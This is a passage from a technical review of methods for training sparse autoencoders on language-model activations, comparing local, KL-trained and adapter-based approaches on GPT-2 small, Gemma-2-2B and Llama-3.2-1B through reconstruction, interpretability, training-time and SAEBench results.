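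Braun and colleagues infer that activations take a different path through the model after a KL-only SAE, and that the model may be reaching its answer by different computations. That is plausible, but large errors at later layers don't establish it. Since layers only add to the activation vector, a mistake at layer 6 stays in it unless a later layer happens to cancel it. With d for the SAE's own error, the error at a later layer k is

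x̂ₖ − xₖ = d + Σ Δⱼ

where Δⱼ is the change in what layer j adds, and the sum runs over the layers between the SAE and layer k. Only the Δ terms are changes in computation. Suppose the SAE leaves out a component that no later layer reads. Every Δ is then zero, the model computes exactly what it did before, and the squared error is still ‖d‖² at every later layer. Later-layer MSE can't separate this case from a real detour. The SAEs in the study do leave things out in ways that matter little to the output: they return shorter vectors, and at least one drops a direction that the model barely uses.

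### Shorter outputs

The output of an SAE is often shorter than its input. On average over all positions except the first, the ratio of the two lengths was:

| Loss, each with an L1 penalty | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| KL | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| KL and later-layer MSE | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Layer normalisation is what makes such short outputs possible. Before an attention or MLP block reads the activation vector, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole vector by a positive number c multiplies the standard deviation by c as well, so (apart from a tiny constant in the division)

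LN(c x) = LN(x)

and the next block receives the same input as before.

The L1 penalty pushes activations down, and KL counteracts this only slightly. It does so because later blocks still add vectors of the original size. Say that x has length 10 and the next block adds a vector a of length 3 at right angles to it. If the SAE returns 0.31x, the block still adds a, which is now about three times as large relative to the rest. The cosine similarity between x + a and 0.31x + a is 0.89, so normalising the sum no longer gives the original result. At layer 10, only two layers are left to add anything, which may be why the SAEs shorten their outputs most there.

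To see how much of the later-layer error came from length, Braun and colleagues centred the activations and scaled them to length one before comparing them. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE then explained far more of the variance in the original activations, but the curves kept their general shape. Both also reproduced the direction of the original vector much less accurately than the local SAE did at the layer where the SAE sits. Some of this gap is expected because the local SAE in this comparison had about twice as many active features, or more.

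GPT-2 small gives the first position in a text an unusually large activation vector, with a length of about 3,000 at layer 6. The KL-only SAE reconstructs a vector 11% as long, while the SAE with later-layer MSE reconstructs one 99% as long. Even if the shorter vector points in the right direction, it is about 2,700 too short, which adds more than seven million to the squared error. A loss with MSE terms penalizes an error that large, whereas a KL loss can leave it unpenalized.

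### A direction that the output barely uses

The clearest difference between two of the dictionaries at layer 10 turned out to be harmless. Braun and colleagues used UMAP, which places similar directions close together on a plane, to map the local SAE's features together with those of the SAE trained on KL and later-layer MSE. One region held 593 local features and only two from the other SAE. The features in that region had no common subject, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the model's activations vary most.

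This is the direction used earlier to show that variance along a direction need not match its influence on the output. It almost exactly matches the direction of the huge vectors at the first position, and the component along it has a smaller peak at the tokens that separate documents. The SAE with later-layer MSE reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first position (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) but poorly everywhere else (0.262). The local SAE reproduced it faithfully.

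Losing the component at those other positions hardly matters, since replacing it there with the component from a different text gave the KL of only 0.01 mentioned earlier. For comparison, inserting the SAE raises cross-entropy by 0.144.

Nearly 600 of the local SAE's 33,000 live features belong to a cluster organised partly around a component that could be replaced by a random one with little effect on the model's output. This is the study's best evidence that a poor reconstruction can be a better description, as the argument for downstream losses predicts. But it covers only one direction at one layer, and the KL is averaged over ordinary text, which could hide a few tokens where the component matters.

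The loss also penalised the SAE in this example unusually lightly for dropping the direction. An omitted component stays missing from the vector at the following layers, so later-layer MSE normally penalises the omission at the next layer. At layer 10 the loss has only one such term, for layer 11, with a fiftieth of the weight used at layers 2 and 6. At those earlier layers, the added terms probably make it harder for the SAE to drop directions the model doesn't use.

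### Different features from different starts

Braun and colleagues measured seed consistency by training each kind of SAE a second time with a different seed. Local SAEs learned similar features both times, as did SAEs trained on KL and later-layer MSE. The KL-only SAEs learned quite different features each time, which is harder to explain by dropped directions. Many different sets of features therefore lead to about the same output distribution, and KL and sparsity alone do little to select among them.

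A benign explanation would be that the features are the same but their directions contain arbitrary components. If later layers ignore a direction u, an SAE can add any amount of u to any of its features without changing the output. Two training runs could then produce features that activate on the same tokens and have the same effect but have different directions. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on Apollo Research's Alignment Forum summary. If this were right, researchers could still trust the features to show which inputs matter to the output.

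The same reader later checked this by comparing the sets of tokens that activate features from two seeds, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was much lower for the KL-only SAEs than for the others. Their encoders, as well as their feature directions, differ across seeds, so the two runs divide up the text differently. The check was informal, but it reproduced the published pattern on the original SAEs and extended it.

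How much this counts against KL-only training depends on how the features will be used. Two different dictionaries may both be faithful, an issue that recurs with the transcoders of 2026. But someone who finds a feature for, say, legal language in a KL-only SAE can't assume that the model has such a unit at that layer, because a second run might have divided the same text differently.

The KL-only features also had little in common with local ones; their closest matches were poor on average, and one group had almost no counterpart. Features trained with later-layer MSE were much closer to the local ones on average, though they fell into two groups, one with good matches and one pointing in very different directions. The same reader pointed out that these scores depend on which dictionary the matching starts from. If four local features surround one end-to-end feature, all four have a good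 match, but only one end-to-end feature does. Matching features one to one for part of the dictionaries gave the same overall result.

### Could features shift towards later layers?

Besides being arbitrary, output-trained features might be at the wrong layer. A feature at layer 6 could represent something that the original model computes only at layer 8 or 9.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. At the full stop ending a sentence in a recipe, for example, the model might separately represent at layer 6 that a sentence has just ended, that the text is a recipe, and that it is giving instructions. Later layers combine these facts and raise the probability of "Then" as the next word. An SAE that preserves the layer 6 state needs three active features. An SAE trained on KL can instead use one feature that activates on the combination and writes the direction for "Then" into the activation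 vector, which the remaining layers carry to the output. If every activation is 2, the L1 penalty falls from 6λ to 2λ. Anyone reading the dictionary would then wrongly conclude that the model already predicts "Then" by layer 6.

Such a shift could go only so far. The encoder computes each feature with one weighted sum and a ReLU, so it can't fully imitate several layers of processing. It also processes one token at a time, while later attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens. Those blocks also carry information from the current token to later ones, so an SAE that discarded this information would damage predictions later in the text.

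How much the shortcut is penalised also depends on the loss. KL alone doesn't penalise it as long as the output is right. With later-layer MSE, writing the direction for "Then" at layer 6 causes an error at every following layer until the one where the original model writes it. Long shifts are therefore penalised heavily, but a one-layer shift is penalised little, because there is no error term at layer 6 and the SAE only has to produce the right activations at layer 7. The combination of KL and same-layer MSE that Karvonen used would penalise even a one-layer shift.

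The hypothesis that output-trained features shift towards what later layers represent has a believable mechanism, but the shift has not been measured directly. Braun and colleagues infer only an altered pathway from the errors at later layers, and a pathway can change without such a shift. Karvonen likewise attributes the poor reconstructions of KL-only SAEs to the existence of several plausible paths through the model. Neither compares the features with what later layers represent.

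Two results from Kaneko and colleagues are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it. They measured how strongly each feature's direction triggers the encoder of every feature at the next layer, and what share of the total goes to the five strongest connections. On GPT-2 small, the share was 0.298 for end-to-end SAEs, 0.206 for ordinary ones and 0.245 for ordinary ones with TopK. End-to-end SAEs had a higher share than ordinary ones on all eight models. Output-trained features therefore have fewer, stronger connections to the next layer. But the dictionary at the next layer was also output-trained, so both could be concentrated on the same output directions, and the calculation leaves out whatever the model does between the two layers.

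End-to-end features were also better for steering, which means changing the model's output by turning features up or down. For the same overall change in the output, they changed the probability that a classifier rated GPT-2 small's text as positive in sentiment by 0.155, compared with 0.124 for ordinary SAEs and 0.138 for ordinary SAEs with TopK. Steering should improve if features shift towards the output, but also if they stay where they are and only leave out irrelevant information.

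### A test for the shift

A direct test would compare output-trained features with local dictionaries from layers 6 to 11. For each feature of a KL-only SAE at layer 6, one would find the feature in each local dictionary whose activations correlate best with its own over a large sample of text. If the features describe layer 6, the best matches should come from the layer 6 dictionary. If they have shifted, the best matches should come from a later layer, and should move back towards layer 6 when the loss includes MSE at later layers.

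The comparison needs a baseline, because each layer passes most of its contents on to the next, so even a local feature from layer 6 will have similar features at layer 8. A second local SAE at layer 6, trained from another seed, would show how quickly matches normally weaken across layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained one SAE on the activations of all layers together and found that a feature was often active at just one layer for a given token, although they had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. This gives some reason to think that matches weaken fast enough for a shift to be visible. The local dictionaries should also be about equally large and equally sparse, since a bigger dictionary offers better matches by chance.

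A rough version of this test would need no new training, because Apollo Research has put every SAE from the study online. Two of the local SAEs, one at layer 6 and one at layer 10, are fairly well matched. The layer 6 SAE has an average of 69.4 active features and 26,000 live features, and the layer 10 SAE has 74.9 active and 28,000 live. It would be evidence of a shift if KL-only features from layer 6 resembled the layer 10 dictionary more than local features from layer 6 do.

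Correlated activations show when a feature is active but not what it writes to the residual stream, so a second measurement should compute the Δ terms from the equation above. If a layer 6 feature now does computation that layer 8 used to do, inserting the SAE should change layer 8's contribution along that feature's direction, even where the output stays the same. If the SAE has only dropped something irrelevant, the Δ terms should be close to zero.

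*From Input to Output* (2026) studied 215 SAE features with reliable descriptions of both the text that activates the feature and the output it promotes. The two descriptions expressed different concepts, or had no established connection, for 70.7% of the features. Finding many such mismatches in a KL-only SAE would therefore be little evidence that its features differ from locally trained ones, unless local SAEs had clearly fewer.

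### Less feature splitting

Local SAEs may be prone to feature splitting, in which a cluster of similar features represents fine distinctions within one category. Braun and colleagues estimated splitting by measuring each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average for the local SAE was 0.166 higher than for the KL-only SAE (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168) and 0.04 higher than for the SAE with later-layer MSE (0.037 to 0.043). The order was the same in almost all runs at the three layers. The local SAEs had more live features, but this didn't explain the differences.

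The larger difference is hard to interpret because a KL-only SAE can make its features less similar by adding components that later layers ignore. If such components make up half of each feature's squared length and are unrelated to one another, two features with identical effects on the output have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so they would look distinct on this measure. The difference of 0.04 is probably more trustworthy because later-layer MSE restricts those components, but it is small.

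For each type of SAE, runs with fewer live features had higher average similarities on this measure. Braun and colleagues call this a sign of less splitting, although by their own reasoning higher similarity should indicate more splitting. They suspect the similarities depend mainly on sparsity or on fidelity to the output.

Reading the features gives a more concrete picture. In the UMAP map of layer 6, Braun and colleagues picked out regions where one kind of feature was unusually common, along with some mixed ones:

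| What the features respond to or predict | Local | KL and later-layer MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Late positions in a text | 91 | 18 |
| Document boundaries and line breaks | 2 | 48 |
| "by" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "at" | 19 | 11 |
| Sentence openers such as "Moreover" | 67 | 3 |

In the region for "by" and "from", the locally trained SAE has separate features for "led by", "killed by", "issued by" and "step-by-step", while the output-trained SAE's features respond to the words in a broad range of contexts. The feature counts alone don't show extra splitting there, because the local SAE has 1.7 times as many live features overall and no more than 1.7 times as many in the "by" and "at" regions.

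The sentence openers are the better example. Some local features activate at the end of a sentence in technical writing and predict words like "Additionally", while others do so in recipes and predict "Then". Another region with much the same theme holds 8 local features and 19 end-to-end ones, which brings the totals to 75 local and 22 end-to-end, still more than three to one. For document boundaries, however, the end-to-end SAE has far more features than the local one, so a downstream loss doesn't merge features everywhere.

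### Interpretability scores

The study's automated interpretability test compared local SAEs with those trained on KL and later-layer MSE. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted activations on 20 strongly activating passages for each of about 200 random features per SAE. Positive differences favour the end-to-end SAE:

| SAEs matched on | Layer | Difference in mean score | 95% confidence interval |
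|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| L0 | 6 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| L0 | 10 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Cross-entropy increase | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy increase | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy increase | 10 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At equal L0, the end-to-end and locally trained SAEs have no detectable difference in score, and the intervals rule out the end-to-end SAEs scoring lower by more than about 0.07. At equal cross-entropy increase, the end-to-end SAEs score higher at layers 2 and 6, and both gains remain significant after correcting for six comparisons.

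The gain seems to come from sparsity. At layer 6, both comparisons use the same end-to-end SAE, which has 36.8 active features. A local SAE with 42.8 active features scored about as well, while one with 69.4 scored 0.10 lower. A downstream loss thus helps indirectly, by allowing a sparser dictionary for the same damage to the output. This pattern doesn't hold at layer 10, where a local SAE with 162.7 active features did no worse than one with 74.9 when each was compared with the same end-to-end SAE.

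Braun and colleagues say in their abstract that end-to-end SAEs come at no cost to interpretability, and in their October 2024 slides they make the narrower claim that SAEs with later-layer MSE are approximately as interpretable as local ones. The scores support the narrower claim. They don't cover KL-only SAEs, whose features differ most from the local ones and change from seed to seed. (Task-based tests came later, and Karvonen got mixed results on SAEBench with KL and same-layer MSE.)

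A good score also would not rule out a shift towards later layers, because a layer 6 feature that had taken over predicting "Then" from those layers would still activate in a context that is easy to describe, the ends of sentences in recipes.

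## Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, 2025: training hours needed to reach a given loss

The main comparisons on GPT-2 small gave each SAE the same amount of text. A researcher with limited GPU time also needs to know which method reaches the lowest loss in a given number of hours, and whether KL training still has an advantage over a baseline without an L1 penalty. Chen and colleagues provide evidence on both questions from TopK SAEs in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

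Each SAE sits after layer 12 and allows 64 active features per token. The Gemma SAEs have 18,432 features and trained on 2 billion tokens, while the Llama SAEs have 16,384 and trained on 4 billion. For each model, one SAE was trained to minimize squared error at its own layer and another to minimize KL divergence alone. The third method keeps the first SAE fixed and adjusts the language model instead.

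### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to finetune a model. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

output = W x + A B x

If W is an m × n matrix, then A is m × r and B is r × n, where the rank r is much smaller than m or n. A square matrix as wide as Gemma-2-2B's activation vector has 5.3 million weights, but a rank-64 adapter for it has only 295,000. A rank-1 adapter can move the matrix's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on x.

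Chen and colleagues put adapters in the attention and MLP blocks, inserted the SAE, and trained only the adapters. They used KL as the only loss, so this method also trains on a downstream loss, but only for 15 million tokens on Gemma and 100 million on Llama. That takes about 130 times fewer backward passes through Gemma than end-to-end training on 2 billion tokens, and 40 times fewer through Llama.

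### Hours to each loss

Chen and colleagues tested how the adapters' results depend on the length of local training. They saved the local SAE after every tenth of its run and trained rank-64 adapters on all layers for each saved copy. The table shows the hours each method took to reach a given cross-entropy loss with the SAE inserted. Without an SAE, the loss is 2.476 for Gemma and 2.548 for Llama.

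| Model | Loss | Local | KL | Local, then adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 59 | 37 | 12 |
| | 2.59 | not reached | 79 | 12 |
| | 2.58 | not reached | 148 | 12 |
| | 2.57 | not reached | 243 | 12 |
| | 2.55 | not reached | not reached | 107 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | not reached | 96 | 9 |
| | 2.72 | not reached | 113 | 12 |
| | 2.71 | not reached | 135 | 19 |
| | 2.70 | not reached | 156 | 70 |
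| | 2.67 | not reached | 213 | not reached |

On Gemma, KL training beat plain local training even when compared by training time. It reached a loss of 2.60 in 37 hours instead of 59, and the local SAE never reached 2.59. But on both models, local training followed by adapters was faster than KL training at every loss that both reached.

Chen and colleagues report a speedup of 3 to 20 times on Gemma. The adapters take 12 hours in each of these rows, probably because the first saved copy of the SAE already had a loss of 2.57 or less once adapted. The speedup therefore grows only because KL training needs more and more time for each further improvement. At a loss of 2.60, the speedup might have been larger than 3 if they had also adapted an earlier copy.

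On Llama, KL training reached a lower final loss than the adapters, 2.67 compared with 2.70. Each reduction of 0.01 took it about 20 hours from 2.73 to 2.70 and 19 hours from 2.70 to 2.67, so it was still improving steadily when the run ended. The adapters took 51 hours to get from 2.71 to 2.70 and went no lower. On Gemma, KL training slowed down instead, with successive reductions of 0.01 taking 42, 69 and 95 hours.

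### How efficient was the local run?

The gap between 37 and 59 hours is less certain than it looks because it depends on how efficiently each method ran. If the adapters' 12 hours correspond to the first tenth of local training and their 107 hours to all of it, the whole local run would have taken about 105 hours and each round of adapter training about an hour and a half. KL training on the same amount of text took at least 243 hours and at most 300, where the chart of these runs ends, which would be 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as the local run.

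The method used earlier to estimate compute per training step implies that KL training for a dictionary of this size should take 4.8 times as much compute as a local run that stops the model at the SAE's layer, or 2.1 times as much if the local run continues to the output, which local training doesn't require. The timings fit the second case better. If the local run did continue to the output, stopping at the SAE's layer would have cut its time from 59 hours to roughly 26, and it would have reached a loss of 2.60 before KL training did.

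This is an inference from rounded times, and slow data loading or other overheads could also explain them. Faster local training would still level off at the same loss. It would also shorten the adapter runs, because most of their 12 hours is local training.

### A smaller advantage than on GPT-2 small

Against a TopK baseline, KL training brings a smaller improvement than it did in 2024, when end-to-end SAEs cut the cross-entropy increase by more than half at equal L0 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. On Gemma, the local SAE ended about 0.12 above the original model's loss and the KL-trained SAE about 0.09 above it, a reduction of roughly a fifth. On Llama, the local SAE stayed more than 0.18 above the original model's loss and the KL-trained SAE got to 0.12, a reduction of at least a third.

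The lack of L1 shrinkage probably explains some of the difference from 2024. The models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training also changed, so it isn't possible to say how much. The adapters' best result on Gemma, 0.07 above the original, is a reduction of 35% to 40%.

### What the adapters correct

Chen and colleagues also fitted adapters for the public *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which use JumpReLU. They adapted only the layers after the SAE, because adapters before it could change how many features are active. After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters had closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap between the model with the SAE and the original model, leaving gaps of 0.01 to 0.17.

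The experiments covered models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, SAEs at several layers of the smallest model, and adapters of ranks from 1 to 256. The improvement was largest for SAEs with few active features, for narrow dictionaries and for the larger models, perhaps because those cases had more lost performance to recover. Higher-rank adapters gave better results, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

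This training didn't change any feature activations, because the SAE and all the layers before it were frozen. The later layers received the same reconstruction as before but learned to use it better. They could do this by correcting a consistent distortion in the SAE's output that the original layers weren't trained to handle, or by inferring information the SAE left out. For example, if no feature records that a text is a recipe, an adapted layer might infer it from features for "flour" and "oven".

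The evidence suggests that the distortion the SAE introduces is simple. Even the lowest-rank adapters closed at least 30% of the gap, and adapting only the layer after the SAE achieved much of the benefit of adapting the whole model. The adapters mostly improved predictions that were already good with the SAE in place, and did comparatively little for the worst ones.

### Several SAEs at once

Tracing a computation through a model often requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors compound. Inserting five *Llama Scope* SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss to almost 10, which Chen and colleagues note is worse than the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. These public SAEs have 131,072 features each, with 50 active per token.

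Training adapters with all the SAEs in place reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 for seven SAEs, and from 3.55 to 2.45 for three. The result for three is lower than the loss with one SAE and no adapters. For seven, perplexity fell from about 2,500 to 16. This makes the model usable with all its SAEs in place, but it also means that the adapters are compensating for much of the damage the SAEs cause. There were no end-to-end dictionaries for comparison, so it isn't known how much of that damage they could have avoided.

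### SAEBench and steering

On SAEBench, Chen and colleagues compared their local Gemma SAE with and without rank-64 adapters on all layers:

| Measure | Local | Local, then adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal, best setting | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Spurious correlation removal, average | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, best setting | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, average | 0.111 | 0.145 |
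| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

Scores improved on the first three tasks and barely changed on the other two measures. The gain on spurious correlation removal shrinks from 0.078 to 0.025 when averaged over settings, so it depends heavily on how many features the test switches off.

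The dictionary is identical in both columns, and the three tasks that improved use only activations from the SAE's layer. Adapters after that layer can't affect those activations, so the gains must come from the earlier adapters, which changed the activations to suit the dictionary better. A concept may therefore have a cleaner feature in the adapted model than in the original. The table includes only the SAE trained with a local loss, so it doesn't show how a KL-trained SAE would have scored.

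SAEBench doesn't measure how features affect the next token, so Chen and colleagues devised a steering test that does. The adapted model did better on this test and, with the SAE inserted, on three standard tests of language models: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The gains on those three are expected, because the adapted model's outputs are closer to the original's. The steering result is more informative about the features, but the adapted layers help produce the effect, so a feature may steer the original model less well than the adapted one.

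### Is the adjusted model still the one to explain?

Karvonen objects that adapters change the language model, while many interpretability projects are about the unmodified one. In their summary for a general audience, Chen and colleagues claim greater confidence only about what "this modified model" is doing.

How serious this is depends on where the adapters are and what the researcher wants to claim. If all the adapters come after the SAE, a feature that is active on legal text is also active on that text in the original model, because nothing before the SAE has changed. But if switching the feature off makes "plaintiff" less likely, the adapted layers may be responsible, and the researcher would have to repeat the test without the adapters. With adapters on every layer, as in the timing and SAEBench comparisons, the claim about legal text needs checking too.

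An end-to-end SAE may also cause the model to compute its answer in an unusual way, as the results on GPT-2 small suggested. But the original weights still perform all the computation after the SAE, and removing the SAE restores the original model's computation. Adapters add computation that no feature describes. A lower loss with adapters is therefore weaker evidence that the features account for the model's behaviour than the same loss from a better dictionary.

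Some evidence also suggests that this kind of training can transfer more than a tolerance for SAE errors. *Resa* (2025) deliberately uses it to teach reasoning. The method trains an SAE on one model's reasoning-related activations, inserts it frozen into a target model, and trains low-rank adapters there with a KL loss. The target keeps the reasoning patterns in its own weights and can use them without the SAE. Chen and colleagues' SAEs come from the same model they adapt, so the adapters have less new material to transfer. Still, *Resa* is a reason to check what else has changed instead of assuming that a small KL means a faithful copy.

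Two models can agree on every answer but compute it differently, so similar outputs wouldn't settle the objection. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for when two models share an interpretation. Two interpretations count as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and the approach doesn't require anyone to write the interpretation down first. Testing a model this way before and after adaptation would address the objection more directly than measuring cross-entropy again.

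The objection is much weaker if a developer is willing to run the adapted model with the SAE inside it, because that is then the model that needs explaining. The developer would have to accept the remaining loss, which is 0.07 on Gemma at best. Someone auditing a model already in use can't do this, so correcting the SAE itself is better for that purpose, especially as Karvonen found that finetuning the SAE slightly outperformed adapters on all layers.

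## Gemma-2-2B, 2025: local training followed by a short output-based finetune

Karvonen also starts from a locally trained SAE but adjusts the SAE rather than the language model. Most experiments use Gemma-2-2B, with TopK and ReLU dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features. Nearly all training uses the local loss, and only the last few percent of the text goes through the rest of the model.

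### The recipe

1. Train the SAE on squared error at its own layer, with an L1 penalty if it is a ReLU SAE.
2. For the last 25 million tokens, insert the SAE into the model, run the text through to the output, and train on squared error plus KL.
3. On every batch, multiply the KL by the ratio of the squared error to the KL, so that the two terms have the same size, and take their average.
4. Lower the learning rate steadily from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero.

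Karvonen also applied this finetuning to fully trained SAEs from the SAEBench collection, using 15 million tokens in the main tests. The from-scratch runs described below skipped step 4 and kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The rescaling in step 3 keeps the total loss the same size as the squared error, so the learning rate and the sparsity penalty from the local phase should still suit it. It also determines how the SAE trades one term against the other. The multiplier has to count as a constant when the gradient is calculated, because otherwise the KL would cancel out. Writing MSE for the squared error, the gradient is then

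½ ∇MSE + ½ (MSE / KL) ∇KL = ½ MSE × ∇ log(MSE × KL)

Each step therefore pushes down the product of KL and squared error, so a 1% fall in one counts as much as a 1% fall in the other, whatever their units. A change that cuts KL by 30% and raises squared error by 20% brings the product to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of its old value, so training favours it.

In ReLU SAEs, the number of active features still drifted somewhat, possibly because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Karvonen added a controller that lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1% after a step with too few active features and raises it by 0.1% otherwise. At that rate, the penalty can double in about 700 steps, which is a tenth of a 15-million-token finetune. TopK SAEs don't need the controller because their sparsity is fixed.

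### 500 million tokens from scratch

To test whether the short finetune performs worse than using the combined loss throughout, Karvonen trained SAEs from scratch in two ways. One group used the combined loss for all 500 million tokens, while the other used squared error for the first 475 million and the combined loss for the rest. Both groups were trained on the same text in the same order, one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. The Gemma SAEs had 65,000 features and allowed 20, 40, 80 or 160 of them to be active per token. To check the results on a second model, Karvonen also trained a pair of smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,000 features and 80 active per token.

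The short finetune matched or beat end-to-end training on cross-entropy with 40, 80 and 160 active features, but did worse with 20. It took about half as long as end-to-end training. By the same count of compute, stopping the forward pass at the SAE's layer during the local phase would reduce the whole run to about a third of the end-to-end compute, or 12% more than local training alone.

The end-to-end runs may have been at a disadvantage, because Karvonen didn't retune the learning rate for them and 500 million tokens may be too few. On GPT-2 small, the SAE trained on KL was still improving slightly at about 800 million tokens, and on Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues' KL run was improving steadily when it ended at 4 billion. The tie between the two methods at 500 million tokens therefore might not hold with longer training. But with that token budget, using the combined loss for the whole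 run brings little benefit at 40 or more active features.

The exception at 20 active features may come from which features the dictionary contains. That choice matters more when each token can have so few, and a short finetune at a low learning rate has little chance to replace features.

Karvonen reports that finetuning removed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the model with the SAE and the model without it. Chen and colleagues' local SAE on Gemma had a gap of about 0.12, which the same reduction would bring down to between 0.06 and 0.10. Both ReLU and TopK SAEs improved substantially, so finetuning does more than correct the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

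### KL with and without squared error

Karvonen calls the combined loss more effective than KL alone, but an appendix shows almost no difference between them in validation loss. Squared error on the training text, however, ends up much worse when KL is the only term. The reason to keep the squared-error term is therefore that it brings the reconstruction closer to the activations it is supposed to describe, with little effect on validation loss.

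That matters more for KL-only training from scratch, where features on GPT-2 small varied widely between seeds. A finetune is short and starts from a locally trained dictionary, so it is less likely to move far from that starting point, even without the squared error. Karvonen's comparison covers one SAE, a TopK dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 features, 80 of them active at a time. The experiments in the next part use the same SAE.

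### A common, simple error

If 25 million tokens can do nearly the same work as 500 million, much of what output training fixes must be easy to fix. Karvonen proposes that locally trained SAEs share a simple error and that quite different methods all correct it. The evidence comes from several smaller interventions:

| What was trained on the output | Result |
|---|---|
| All the SAE's weights | The largest gain |
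| Rank-16 adapters on every layer of the model | Slightly smaller |
| Rank-16 adapters only after the SAE | Much smaller |
| A low-rank linear correction to the SAE's output | About 60% of the gain from finetuning the SAE |
| A small two-layer network that corrects the SAE's output | About 60% |
| A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights | More than half |

The lead over adapters on every layer is small, and stronger adapters might close it, since Chen and colleagues used rank 64 and found that higher ranks helped. The rank-2 result is the most striking, because a rank-2 change to the decoder has only about 136,000 weights, while a dictionary of this size has 151 million in its decoder alone. Such a change can move the reconstruction along only two new directions, by amounts that depend on which features are active.

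Karvonen also found that training a linear correction or the small network after a full finetune brought very little further improvement, and takes this as a sign that the methods fix the same thing.

For the linear correction, this outcome was nearly guaranteed. If the SAE's output is Dh + c and the correction multiplies it by (I + UV), the result is

(I + UV)(D h + c) = D′h + c′

with D′ = D + UVD and c′ = c + UVc. A finetuned decoder can already be any such D′, so it had every opportunity to make the same correction itself. The small network is better evidence because no decoder can absorb it. Even there, diminishing returns could produce the same pattern, since every method lowers the same loss and each leaves less for the next. The results with very few trainable weights support a simple error more directly than the failure to add up does.

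What the error could be is less obvious. The explanation at the start, that squared error favours directions with high variance over those the output depends on, applies to the choice of features. It doesn't apply to the decoder once the features are chosen. Using the quadratic approximation from before, with d for the reconstruction error and H for the output's sensitivity, suppose that H is the same for every token and that the activations h are fixed. The decoder that minimises the average of dᵀHd satisfies

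H · E[d hᵀ] = 0

where E is the average over tokens. When H is invertible, this is the same as E[d hᵀ] = 0, the condition for the lowest squared error. An unrestricted decoder fits every direction as well as the features allow, so weighting some directions more heavily changes nothing.

A linear correction can therefore help a fully trained SAE only if one of these assumptions fails, and at least two probably do. SAE errors are often too large for the quadratic formula, and the output's sensitivity varies from token to token. For example, a feature might be equally active on ten tokens, while the activation's true component along its direction is 1 on nine of them and 3 on the tenth, where the output is ten times as sensitive. The local loss is lowest when the feature writes the plain average, 1.2. KL weights the tenth token ten times as heavily, so it is lowest at 39/19, or about 2.05. Moving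 from 1.2 to 2.05 reduces KL by 42% and triples the squared error, but the feature is still active on the same tokens.

The local run may not have converged, and part of the improvement may also have come from the low, falling learning rate. Continuing to train with the local loss, for the same number of tokens and on the same learning rate schedule as the finetune, would show how much.

Whatever the source, these results suggest that much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding better features. The weight changes are consistent with this. In both TopK SAEs and the larger ReLU SAE, finetuning changed the decoder more than the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. The exception was the ReLU SAE with 16,000 features, whose encoder changed more than its decoder.

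*ScopeSAE* reports a cleaner version of the experiment. It trains a single SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and picks the layer separately for each token. In a side test, it freezes the encoder and finetunes only the decoder, on squared error plus KL. KL fell from 495 to 98. (These must be totals over many tokens, so the ratio is the only informative part.) The feature activations did not change, so all of the improvement came from changes in what the features add to the reconstruction. But this SAE was unusual and had a lot to recover, since an ordinary TopK SAE in the same study had a KL of 109 without any finetuning.

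In that test, finetuning lowered KL but raised cross-entropy on the actual next token. Before finetuning, cross-entropy was 0.20 lower with the SAE's reconstruction than with the model's own activations. Afterwards it was 0.07 higher. KL training pulls the output back towards the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which is usually what someone studying that model wants.

### SAEBench results

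Karvonen ran the SAEBench tasks on finetuned SAEs and, in a separate comparison, on the SAEs trained from scratch. The table shows the direction of the changes relative to local training, with a dash where Karvonen describes no clear change:

| Task | ReLU, finetuned | TopK, finetuned | End-to-end from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Better | – | – |
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse |
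| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Unlearning | – | Worse | – |
| Feature absorption | – | – | Worse |

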